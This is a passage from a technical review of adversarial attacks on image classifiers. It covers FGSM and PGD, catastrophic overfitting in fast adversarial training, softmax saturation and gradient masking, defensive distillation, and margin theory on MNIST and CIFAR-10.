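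In the ReLU networks of Agrawal and colleagues, a ten-step attack lowers accuracy by 98.56 points and a one-step attack lowers it by 96.64, or 98% as much. But a one-step attack can succeed even when the network is far from linear, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap. Suppose the gap starts at 5 and the initial slope predicts −20 at the end of the step, but the true value there is −2 because many units have switched. The prediction is wrong by 18, and the attack still succeeds because the gap is negative.

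Hummel and colleagues' results at several budgets suggest that this matters in practice. The last column gives the points FGSM removes as a share of those PGD removes.

| Budget | Points removed by FGSM | Points removed by PGD | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 14.0 | 23.5 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 38.4 | 66.2 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 70.7 | 92.6 | 76% |
| 0.30 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 99% |

FGSM achieves the smallest share of PGD's damage at small budgets, even though the network should look most linear there because the gradient has the least room to change. At 0.3 the share is high mainly because errors are so common that both attacks find one for nearly every image. The results at 0.15 are more informative about the network's shape. FGSM missed about two-fifths of the damage that PGD did, which is hard to explain by competition between rival digits alone.

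Networks also differ. Against the standard network of Chan and colleagues, described earlier, FGSM did far worse than PGD even at 0.3.

### Measurements along the path

A better test would measure the logit gap at many points between the image and its FGSM version and compare each value with the first-order prediction. The cosine between the gap's gradient at the image and its gradient at each of these points would distinguish changes in the gradient's direction from changes in its length.

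Goodfellow and colleagues' logit plot for a single "4" comes close to meeting the first half of this test, and its few bends are consistent with a gradient that is useful but inexact. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested many more images, on networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They counted the regions between each image and an FGSM version that the network misclassified, then did the same for a random perturbation of the same size. In one set of results for standard networks, the FGSM path crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as the random path. The middle half of the images had ratios from 0.99 to 1.76, so the FGSM path crossed more regions for most images but not all.

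Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear explanation rests on the false assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. This is a strict reading of the explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues called networks "too linear to resist", and a step along the sign of the gradient can work across any number of regions if the gradients in those regions roughly agree.

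Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested the weaker version, which they accept might be enough. Along the FGSM path, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average. This is a serious problem for predicting how much the output changes, but what it means for the direction of the attack is less clear. If the error is the length of the difference divided by the length of the original gradient, turning the gradient through a right angle without changing its length gives 141%, and reversing it gives 200%. An average above 250% must then involve some gradients that grew longer. A gradient that grew to 3.5 times its length without turning would also give 250%, and FGSM would remain the best possible attack.

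A standard MNIST network is not linear over a step of 0.3 per pixel, though a step computed from its initial gradient usually causes an error. How closely the gradients along that step agree in direction remains uncertain.

### The loss landscape in the box

Mądry and colleagues explored more of the box by starting PGD from many random points, up to 100,000 for a single image. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values from every start, with no extreme outliers. The L2 distance between two end points was close to that between two random points of the box, which is about 6.9 for MNIST if we ignore clipping. The loss dipped along the line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point.

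If the gap between the correct digit's logit and a rival's were linear, it would be lowest at one corner of the box. With ten digits, linear logits can still produce several separate maxima of the loss, roughly one per rival, and the loss dips between them because it is convex. A large number of widely scattered maxima is therefore evidence of nonlinear logits, but a dip between maxima is not.

Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, which to first order should lower the loss. The match between perturbations and the gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew. When Tramèr and colleagues earlier searched for many perpendicular attack directions, they looked only for directions that agree with the gradient, so they would have missed perturbations that go against it. Mądry and colleagues don't report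 how common those perturbations are, and they describe MNIST and CIFAR-10 together, so their findings are good evidence that the linear picture is incomplete but don't measure how far it fails at 0.3.

The loss landscape helps explain why FGSM works so well on standard networks. If the loss is high in many parts of the box, an attack can succeed without moving in the best direction.

### Training against a single step

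Adversarial training with FGSM is meant to lower the loss at one point in each box. The loss there may fall because the network becomes correct throughout the box, or because its gradient at the image changes so that FGSM picks a point the network classifies correctly while errors remain elsewhere. The second outcome is possible only if the network is nonlinear inside the box, because FGSM would find the errors in a linear network.

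Gradient descent does not push the network directly toward the second outcome, but the objective doesn't penalise it either. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the training gradient does not include how the perturbation will change with the weights.

Mądry and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained on FGSM examples at 0.3 fitted those examples but did poorly on unaltered digits and had no resistance to PGD. They attribute this to label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation and produces only a narrow range of patterns, so a network can learn to identify the label from the perturbation. The clearest sign of this is higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones. A wide network they trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered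 images, 95.1% of images perturbed by FGSM and none of those perturbed by PGD.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training images that later determines a network's answer. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation is the planted pattern.

The failure can be sudden, and researchers then call it catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed it in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Within about one pass through the data:

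| Measurement on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded 1.05 times the FGSM loss, so FGSM's single step had been nearly as effective as PGD's many.

A common remedy is to start FGSM from a random point of the box. Its inventors suggested that this makes the training examples more varied, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea and rejected it. They moved every PGD training example to a corner of the box, which removed the variety, and accuracy under attack was 50.64% compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They argue instead that the random start shortens the perturbation. For a box of half-width $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions and a step of $\alpha$, its root-mean-square L2 norm is

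$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\epsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}.$$

With the recommended $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, the random-start perturbation is 0.89 times as long as an FGSM step in L2. In the experiments, linearisation error depended strongly on L2 length even when the maximum norm was fixed, and it was larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones. Plain FGSM with a shorter step of 7/255 worked as well as the random start, giving 45.35% robust accuracy against 45.60%, while the full step gave 36.35%. All three results used early stopping. The random start only postponed the problem, and robustness still fell to zero at a budget of 10/255.

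The cause does not have to be a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer of four convolutional filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. On an unaltered image it was off almost everywhere, but slight random noise switched it on at nearly half of the positions. For a network with only one such filter and equal outgoing weights, the alignment between two images is

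$$\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the positions at which the filter is on in each image, and $n_{\text{both}}$ counts those at which it is on in both. If it is on at 2 of 200 positions before the noise and at 100 after it, including the first two, the alignment is $2/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.14. Setting the real filter to zero raised the network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

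Networks acquire this kind of curvature during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a very wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 at any perturbation size. Their proof assumes that pixel values are spread evenly between black and white, which is not true of MNIST, but the result agrees with the high alignment they measured in deep networks at the start of training.

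In the newest work, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) investigates why training does not undo the damage. Pan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Over one such interval, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. Finer measurements showed that the curvature came first, with the cosine declining for 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell.

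Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so minimizing the training loss does little to bring the weights back. Pan resets the weights to their average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. Combined with other changes to the training, this prevented every collapse. The reset failed with plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifted too.

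These experiments use a budget of about 0.03, a tenth of the one on MNIST. They show in detail how a single-step attack can stop being useful during training. The label leaking that Mądry and colleagues saw at 0.3 looks like the same failure, but it is less certain that it develops in the same way.

### Penalties on curvature

If curvature lets a network defeat FGSM without becoming robust, penalising curvature should prevent this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. Unlike the gradient penalties described earlier, this term depends only on the gradients' directions, so shrinking the gradients does not reduce it. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation size tried, up to 32/255 (about 0.125), but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. *SORA* (2026) reviews other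 remedies, which add noise, adapt the step size for each image or penalise abnormal adversarial examples.

Qin and colleagues began with the number of PGD steps used in training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, too few steps produced a very curved loss and no robustness:

| PGD steps in training | Linearisation error | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
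| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

They then trained on the ordinary loss plus two penalties, one on the linearisation error and one on the first-order change at the point where that error is largest. The reason follows from the definition of $\gamma$. For every perturbation $\delta$ in the box,

$$|L(x + \delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(x),$$

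so the loss can't change much if both terms are small. Even with the second penalty switched off and only two steps to search for the largest error, the network kept 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack. Two-step adversarial training had left nothing.

With both penalties available, a larger network reached 52.81%, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training. CURE, a curvature penalty, reached 45.51%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had proposed it after observing that adversarial training makes the loss less curved. It targets curvature near the gradient direction, where they had found the most curvature, instead of searching for the worst point in the box.

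The advantage may not extend to large perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Qin and colleagues' method was 47.0% accurate under attack at 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. At 16/255 both were only about 6% accurate, and the linearity penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images far more. We can't tell from these results what such penalties would do for MNIST at 0.3.

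### Why robust networks can be more linear

Robust networks are often more linear than standard ones, even though linearity makes attacks easy to compute. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions along paths of the same length in networks trained for robustness. A network can be both linear and robust because a linear function can have a small slope.

The same reasoning applied to the logit gap gives a lower bound for every point $x'$ in the box:

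$$g(x') \ge g(x) - \epsilon\|\nabla_x g(x)\|_1 - \gamma_g(x),$$

where $\gamma_g$ is the linearisation error of the gap. Here are three invented networks, each with a gap of 5 at the original image. Clipping is ignored.

| Network | Largest first-order drop | Linearisation error | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, nearly linear | 15 | 2 | The gap is at most −8 after one gradient-sign step, an error |
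| Shallow at the image, strongly curved | 1 | 12 | One step may fail although errors exist |
| Shallow, nearly linear | 2 | 1 | The gap is at least 2 everywhere, so the box is safe |

Training on PGD examples can move a network towards the last row, while FGSM training with a large budget can leave it in the second row. A standard MNIST network is steep, as in the first row, but considerably more curved.

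Softmax strengthens the link between linearity and small slopes when linearity is measured on the loss. As the example with a gap of 2 showed, the loss curves whenever the perturbation changes the logits appreciably, even if they change linearly. Qin and colleagues prove that if the network classifies an image with reasonable confidence and a quadratic approximation to the loss is accurate, a small linearisation error implies a small first-order change in the loss. Penalising curvature therefore also penalises slope, which explains how their method could work without a separate slope penalty. The drop in the number of regions is separate evidence, because that count does not involve softmax.

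A robust network still has to be nonlinear somewhere. The boxes around the two closest MNIST training images with different labels are only 0.137 apart at the pixel where the gap is largest, and the predicted label must change between them. The first-layer thresholds in the network of Mądry and colleagues suit this task because they remove small changes to a black pixel but not large ones.

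## How softmax saturation hides or distorts the gradient

FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the loss, which depends on both the logits and softmax. Softmax saturates when it gives the correct digit a probability very close to 1. The gradient then nearly vanishes, even if a misclassified image lies close by. An attack that depends on the gradient's size can then fail, which is one form of gradient masking.

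### The softmax gradient

Let $t_k$ be 1 for the true digit $y$ and 0 for every other digit. The cross-entropy loss is $L = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so its derivative with respect to each logit is the probability minus the target, $p_k - t_k$. The chain rule then gives the input gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)\nabla_x z_k = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \nabla_x (z_k - z_y).$$

The second form follows because the probabilities add up to 1. It is the earlier formula for softmax regression, with the gradients of a deep network's logits in place of fixed weights. Taking out the total probability of the wrong digits separates the size of the gradient from its direction:

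$$\nabla_x L = (1 - p_y)\sum_{k \neq y} q_k \nabla_x (z_k - z_y), \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_y}.$$

The factor $1 - p_y$ is tiny when the network is confident and correct. The weights $q_k$ add up to 1 and determine how much each wrong digit influences the direction. Suppose the correct logit leads the runner-up by 10, the third digit by 13 and the other seven by 15. Rescaling the logits changes both parts of the gradient:

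| Logits multiplied by | $1 - p_y$ | Runner-up's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.000000002 | 99.7% |

The larger the logits, the more the runner-up dominates the gradient. That doesn't always help the attacker, because the runner-up at the original image may not be the easiest digit to reach within the box.

FGSM works at any of these scales because it uses only the signs of the gradient, which don't change when the gradient is multiplied by a positive number. The softmax denominator cancels for the same reason in the expression that Dou and colleagues derive for softmax regression. A derivative of $10^{-20}$ still moves its pixel by the full 0.3, and only a derivative of exactly zero leaves the pixel unchanged.

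### When rounding changes the direction

Computers usually store logits and probabilities as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant decimal digits. Software normally subtracts the largest logit before computing softmax. For a correctly classified image whose second-largest logit is well above the rest, the denominator is then approximately $1 + e^{-g}$, where $g$ is the gap between the two largest logits. Once $e^{-g}$ falls below $2^{-24}$, at a gap of about 17, the sum rounds to 1. The correct digit's computed probability is then exactly 1, so its term in the gradient, $(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y$, is zero.

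The rival's probability survives much longer, because 32-bit numbers can be as small as about $10^{-38}$ without losing precision. Between a gap of about 17 and one of about 87, the computed gradient is therefore not zero but wrong:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \nabla_x z_k.$$

An attack that follows the rounded gradient raises the rival's logit without trying to lower the correct one. If brightening a pixel raises the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the rival's at a rate of 1, the attacker should darken it. But the rounded gradient contains only the rival's +1, so FGSM brightens it. The error sets in gradually as the gap between the two logits grows. At a gap of 15, rounding can already change the correct digit's term by 10% or more. Well beyond 87, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, and the attack has no gradient left.

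*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrates the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had proposed as robust. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was zero, and a 100-step PGD attack did little damage. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective.

### A tiny gradient close to the boundary

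In the earlier example of rescaled logits, the loss gradient shrank while the boundary stayed where it was. One network can even have a smaller loss gradient than another and a closer boundary. The following example compares two invented networks that classify only 3s and 7s, both given the same image of a 3. Their logits are exactly linear, and the example ignores clipping.

| | Network A | Network B |
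|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 20 | 2 |
| L1 norm of the gap's gradient | 200 | 4 |
| L1 norm of the loss gradient | 0.0000004 | 0.48 |
| Distance to the boundary, per pixel | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Gap after the worst change of 0.3 | −40 | 0.8 |

Network A's loss gradient is about a million times smaller than network B's, yet its decision boundary is five times closer to the input. A defence that turned B into A would make the loss gradient nearly vanish and the network much easier to fool.

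### Defensive distillation

In 2015 a well-known defence produced small gradients of this kind without moving the boundary much. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It divides the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
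2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

One attack tested on defensively distilled networks completely changes up to 112 pixels, chosen by their effect on the network's outputs, and stops once the network gives a chosen wrong digit. On MNIST it succeeded for 95.89% of targets without distillation, 24.67% at a temperature of 5 and 0.45% at 100. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell only from 99.51% to 99.05% at a temperature of 20. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested FGSM at 0.3 per pixel, which fooled the standard network on 88.03% of the test images and the network distilled at a temperature of 100 on fewer than 1.5%.

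Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues originally argued that distillation makes a network smoother. A high temperature reduces the derivatives of the probabilities during training, and they expected the weights to keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. As evidence, they reported that on CIFAR-10, with distillation at a temperature of 100, the average size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. But they computed in 32 bits, and numbers that small are at the edge of what that format can represent.

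Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, gave a simpler explanation. Training at temperature $T$ fits $z/T$ to the labels, so the network learns logits about $T$ times larger than usual. When the division is removed after training, softmax receives these larger logits directly. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average in their standard MNIST network and 482 in the one distilled at $T = 100$. At that ratio, a gap of 3 between two logits becomes about 250, so the wrong digits' probabilities round to zero. The gradients of the logits grow too, so the distance to the decision boundary need not change.

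The same figures suggest that rounding rarely affected their standard network. A logit gap can't exceed the sum of the absolute logits, so that network's average gap was at most 5.8, far below 17. Other networks may have larger gaps because logits can keep growing during training.

Dividing the distilled network's logits by $T$ restored the gradients. With that and two smaller changes to the attack, Carlini and Wagner made the network output the chosen wrong digit for 96.4% of images, changing an average of 36 pixels. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against the standard network.

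### Attacking the logits directly

Their longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), avoids softmax altogether. To make the network answer $t$, the attack minimises

$$\max\Big(\max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t,\; 0\Big)$$

together with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. This function reaches zero when no other logit exceeds that of the target. It always succeeded on MNIST, and the average change per pixel was almost the same with and without distillation:

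| Chosen wrong digit | Standard network | Distilled at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest for each image | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Hardest for each image | 0.23 | 0.25 |

All these averages are below 0.3. FGSM at 0.3 had fooled a network on fewer than 1.5% of images, even though that network typically had errors at about half that distance. In a separate test with temperatures from 1 to 100, the average L2 distance to an error had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

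A second test attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. It computed perturbations on a standard network and required the wrong digit to lead by a set amount on that network. When the required lead reached 40, every perturbation also fooled the distilled network. Between two standard networks, a lead of 20 was enough.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target class's logit rose almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. Softmax turned this rise into an S-shaped probability curve that is nearly flat at the start, which makes the search for an adversarial image harder.

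An attack that uses logits can still fail, as one version of the original pixel-changing attack did against distillation. The attack weighs changes in all logits equally, so it may reject a useful pixel because brightening it would also raise the logit of a very unlikely digit from −100 to −90. Distillation makes such irrelevant changes larger.

When Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a network with label smoothing, using targets of 0.9 for the correct digit and small values for the others, their attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They thought distillation did better because the first network's probabilities show which digits resemble each other. Saturation may also explain the difference, because a target of 0.9 discourages very large logit gaps and so keeps the gradient from vanishing.

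If saturation were the only obstacle, dividing the logits by $T$ should also have made FGSM succeed, but FGSM still failed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* does not explain why. FGSM could fail this way if the network's function curves sharply inside the box. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that attacks simpler than Carlini and Wagner's also defeat distillation, and argues that distillation cannot stop any attack that aims for a chosen wrong digit.

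An attack aiming for digit $t$ lowers $-\log p_t$, whose gradient is $\sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_t$, where $z_k$ is the logit for digit $k$. When the correct digit $y$ has probability 1, this gradient equals $\nabla_x(z_y - z_t)$, so saturation does not shrink it. However, the software has to compute the loss directly from the logits. If it rounds $p_t$ to zero before taking the logarithm, the gradient is lost, which may be why older targeted attacks failed against distilled networks.

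### An iterated attack that left 81% correct

Saturation may also explain why Agrawal and colleagues' PGD attack left a ReLU network at 81.20% accuracy, while I-FGSM reduced a network of the same design to 0.06%. The PGD attack's settings appear thorough. For each of the first 2,000 test images, it ran 100 searches from random points in the box, each with 100 steps, and counted a success if any step produced an error.

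It differs from the usual PGD in how it moves. Instead of taking a fixed step along the sign of each derivative, it used AdaDelta, an optimiser designed for training networks. AdaDelta changes pixel $i$ by

$$\Delta x_i = \frac{\sqrt{U_i + \kappa}}{\sqrt{G_i + \kappa}}\, g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss, $G_i$ is a running average of its square, $U_i$ is a running average of the squares of earlier steps, and $\kappa$ is a small constant. Both averages start at zero. With the default settings in PyTorch, the software library used in these experiments, $\kappa$ is $10^{-6}$ and each new value enters its average with a weight of 0.1. The first step then depends on the size of the derivative:

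- If the derivative is large, the pixel moves by about 0.003, whatever the exact value.
- If the derivative is well below 0.001, the two square roots nearly cancel and the pixel moves by about $g_i$ itself.

Suppose the logit gap at a starting point is 10 and a pixel changes the gap at a rate of 0.1. The derivative of the loss is then about 0.0000045, so 100 AdaDelta steps move the pixel by only about 0.0005, while I-FGSM moves it by 0.03 in a single step. Saturation combined with AdaDelta could stall the search even when the gap is far too small for rounding to matter.

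An earlier version of the experiment gives some support to this. In *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, De Alfaro (2018) also measured accuracy under random noise, mixing 70% of each image with 30% of random pixel values. For a fully black or white pixel, this is the same as picking a random value from the range the perturbation allows. With one random draw per image, the ReLU networks averaged 79.36% accuracy. The 100 searches lowered accuracy no further, as we would expect if they hardly moved from their starting points.

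De Alfaro's explanation is instead that sign steps move every pixel by the full amount, while following the gradient mostly changes the pixels with the largest derivatives. But AdaDelta at first moves every pixel by a similar amount unless the derivatives are very small, so this explanation may also depend on saturation.

Neither paper isolates the cause, and their results disagree. The 2018 version reports 67.40% for the ReLU network with 20 searches per image on 5,000 images, although more searches should lower accuracy, not raise it. If only the number of searches had changed, accuracy would have been at least 81% on the first 2,000 images and at most about 58% on the 3,000 not used in the later test. Such a large gap within one test set seems unlikely, so something else about the attack or the network probably changed too.

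Softmax can't be the whole cause either. Agrawal and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid units with squared error and no softmax, and the same attack left it with 40.75% accuracy, while I-FGSM reduced such networks to 0.11%. Sigmoid units also saturate. For an output unit with value $a$ and target $t$, the derivative of the squared error contains the factors $(a - t)$ and $a(1 - a)$, which both shrink as the output approaches a target of 0 or 1. Repeating the attack with sign steps, and then with AdaDelta applied to the logit gap, would show how much the update rule and the loss each contribute.

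A weak attack also produces poor training data. De Alfaro trained a ReLU network on examples from this version of PGD and found that it resisted PGD but did badly under FGSM and I-FGSM. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained with sign steps, did well under both kinds of attack.

### Choosing a loss for the attack

To avoid saturation, an attacker can maximise the negative logit gap, $-g(x)$. Researchers call this the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. Its gradient still grows or shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein remove that dependence with the difference of logits ratio:

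$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the earlier example with leads of 10 and 13, the ratio is $-10/13$ at every scale. Their earlier work, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also proves that an attack based on the gradients of logit differences gives the same result however large the logits are.

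A newer approach keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits before every step. Unlike the CW loss, it keeps the influence of all the wrong digits. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose the scale that maximizes the coefficient of the runner-up's gradient relative to a fixed rounding error. With only one competing digit, the best gap between the rescaled logits is about 1.28.

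Rescaling the loss affects measured robustness much more on some networks than on others. For one CIFAR-10 defence, it reduced accuracy under a 100-step attack from 79.12% to 40.12%. On five MNIST networks trained to resist changes of 0.3 per pixel, it altered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. Ordinary cross-entropy did slightly better than the CW and DLR losses on all five. AutoAttack found up to 3.7 percentage points more errors than PGD with the rescaled loss, so saturation probably did not hide the errors that PGD missed on those networks.

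Yu and colleagues did not test standard MNIST networks, but a better loss could make little difference there, because I-FGSM with ordinary cross-entropy already leaves almost no image correctly classified. Softmax affects the direction an attack moves and whether it has a gradient to follow. Whether any image within 0.3 per pixel is misclassified depends only on the logits, so changing the softmax temperature cannot add or remove errors.

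## Where cross-entropy training puts the decision boundary

Rescaling the logits doesn't change which inputs the network misclassifies, but it can greatly change the training loss. For the earlier image with a logit gap of 2 and one rival digit, multiplying the logits by 5 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.000045. Standard training can therefore reach a very small loss without moving the boundary away from the training images.

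### Two kinds of margin

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between margins in output space and input space. The output-space margin is the logit gap, which is easy to compute. The input-space margin is the distance from an image to the nearest point with a different label, which is very hard to compute for a deep network. Only the input-space margin protects against perturbations, but cross-entropy depends only on the logits.

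Larger weights alone can widen a network's logit gaps. In a ReLU network with $D$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by $c > 0$ multiplies every logit by $c^D$. With four layers, making the weights 50% larger makes the logits about five times larger without changing any predictions.

Images that the network already classifies well also have little influence on training. With one rival digit, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is

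$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}},$$

which has a size of 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. This factor multiplies the image's contribution to every weight update, just as it shrinks the input gradient during an attack. Other things being equal, an image with a gap of 10 has about 1/2,600 of the influence of an image with a gap of 2, even if the boundary is equally close to both.

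### The bias of long training

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, larger weights always lower the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. The weights keep growing during training, and the position of the boundary depends on their direction. Many directions fit the training data equally well, but gradient descent tends to reach some rather than others. This tendency is called its implicit bias.

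*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2018) shows that if a linear classifier can separate the two classes, the weights of logistic regression converge in direction to those of a hard-margin support vector machine. The decision boundary of that machine has the largest possible L2 distance to the nearest training point.

This happens because an image's influence fades as its gap grows. An image with a large gap $g$ has an influence of roughly $e^{-g}$, so an image with a gap of 5 has about 150 times the influence of one with a gap of 10. If the weights double, the gaps become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the images with the smallest gaps affect the direction of the weights.

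In a linear model, dividing the gap by the length of the weight vector gives the L2 distance to the boundary, so the two kinds of margin agree. But a boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest image can still be close to most of the others. This happened with Tanay and Griffin's linear SVMs when weaker regularisation brought them closer to a hard margin.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to deep networks. They assume that scaling all the weights $\theta$ by $c$ scales the logits by $c^D$, as in the ReLU networks above. Growing the weights then has no effect on the normalised, or parameter-space, margin:

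$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_n g(x_n)}{\|\theta\|_2^{D}},$$

where the minimum runs over the training images. They prove that a smoothed version of this margin never decreases once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training image is classified correctly. For ReLU networks the proof also assumes infinitely small training steps. It is simplest for the exponential loss $\mathcal{L} = \sum_n e^{-g_n}$, where $g_n$ is the gap of image $n$. Write $\rho$ for the length of the weight vector and let the smoothed margin be $\tilde\gamma = \log(1/\mathcal{L})/\rho^D$.

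1. With infinitely small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights.
2. Split the movement of the weights into a part that lengthens the weight vector and a part that turns it. The scaling rule gives the rate of lengthening:
$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{d\rho^2}{dt} = D\sum_n e^{-g_n} g_n \;\ge\; D\,\mathcal{L}\log\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}}.$$
3. Combining the two facts shows that the smoothed margin cannot fall, and that it rises whenever the weights turn:
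$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma \;\ge\; D\Big(\frac{d}{dt}\log\rho\Big)^{-1}\Big\|\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\theta}{\rho}\Big\|_2^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

The weights' direction also approaches a stationary point of this problem:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that } g(x_n) \ge 1 \text{ for every training image } x_n.$$

A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a linear model, such a point is the best solution, but for a deep network it may not be. The results also hold for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

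The parameter-space margin gives only a lower bound on the input-space margin. If $\beta$ is the fastest rate at which the normalised network's gap can change with the input, the distance to the boundary is at least $\bar\gamma/\beta$. A larger $\bar\gamma$ doesn't guarantee a larger distance, because $\beta$ may grow too.

### Training far longer on MNIST

To test whether long training improves robustness, Lyu and Li trained a network with the same layer sizes as Mądry and colleagues' network. They removed the added constants from every layer except the first, so that the logits scaled with the weights as the theorem requires. At a constant learning rate the margin grew very slowly, so they raised the rate as the loss fell. They then compared the network at five points in its training:

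| Passes through the data | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The last loss corresponds to a logit gap of about 2,000 on the hardest training images, so an attack on cross-entropy would have had no gradient to follow. Lyu and Li instead measured L2 robustness with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the logits.

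Robustness improved on both training and test images, but not in proportion to the margin. Between 935 and 10,000 passes, the normalised margin grew 2.6-fold, while robustness barely changed at some perturbation sizes. Lyu and Li suggest that $\beta$ may have changed during training. On test images, the five versions were almost equally robust to L2 perturbations below 0.2, and the gains appeared only at larger sizes.

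These results suggest that longer training moves the boundary somewhat further away. They don't show how the network would perform at 0.3 per pixel, where a perturbation has an L2 norm of roughly 4.5 to 5.

### When the data lie away from the origin

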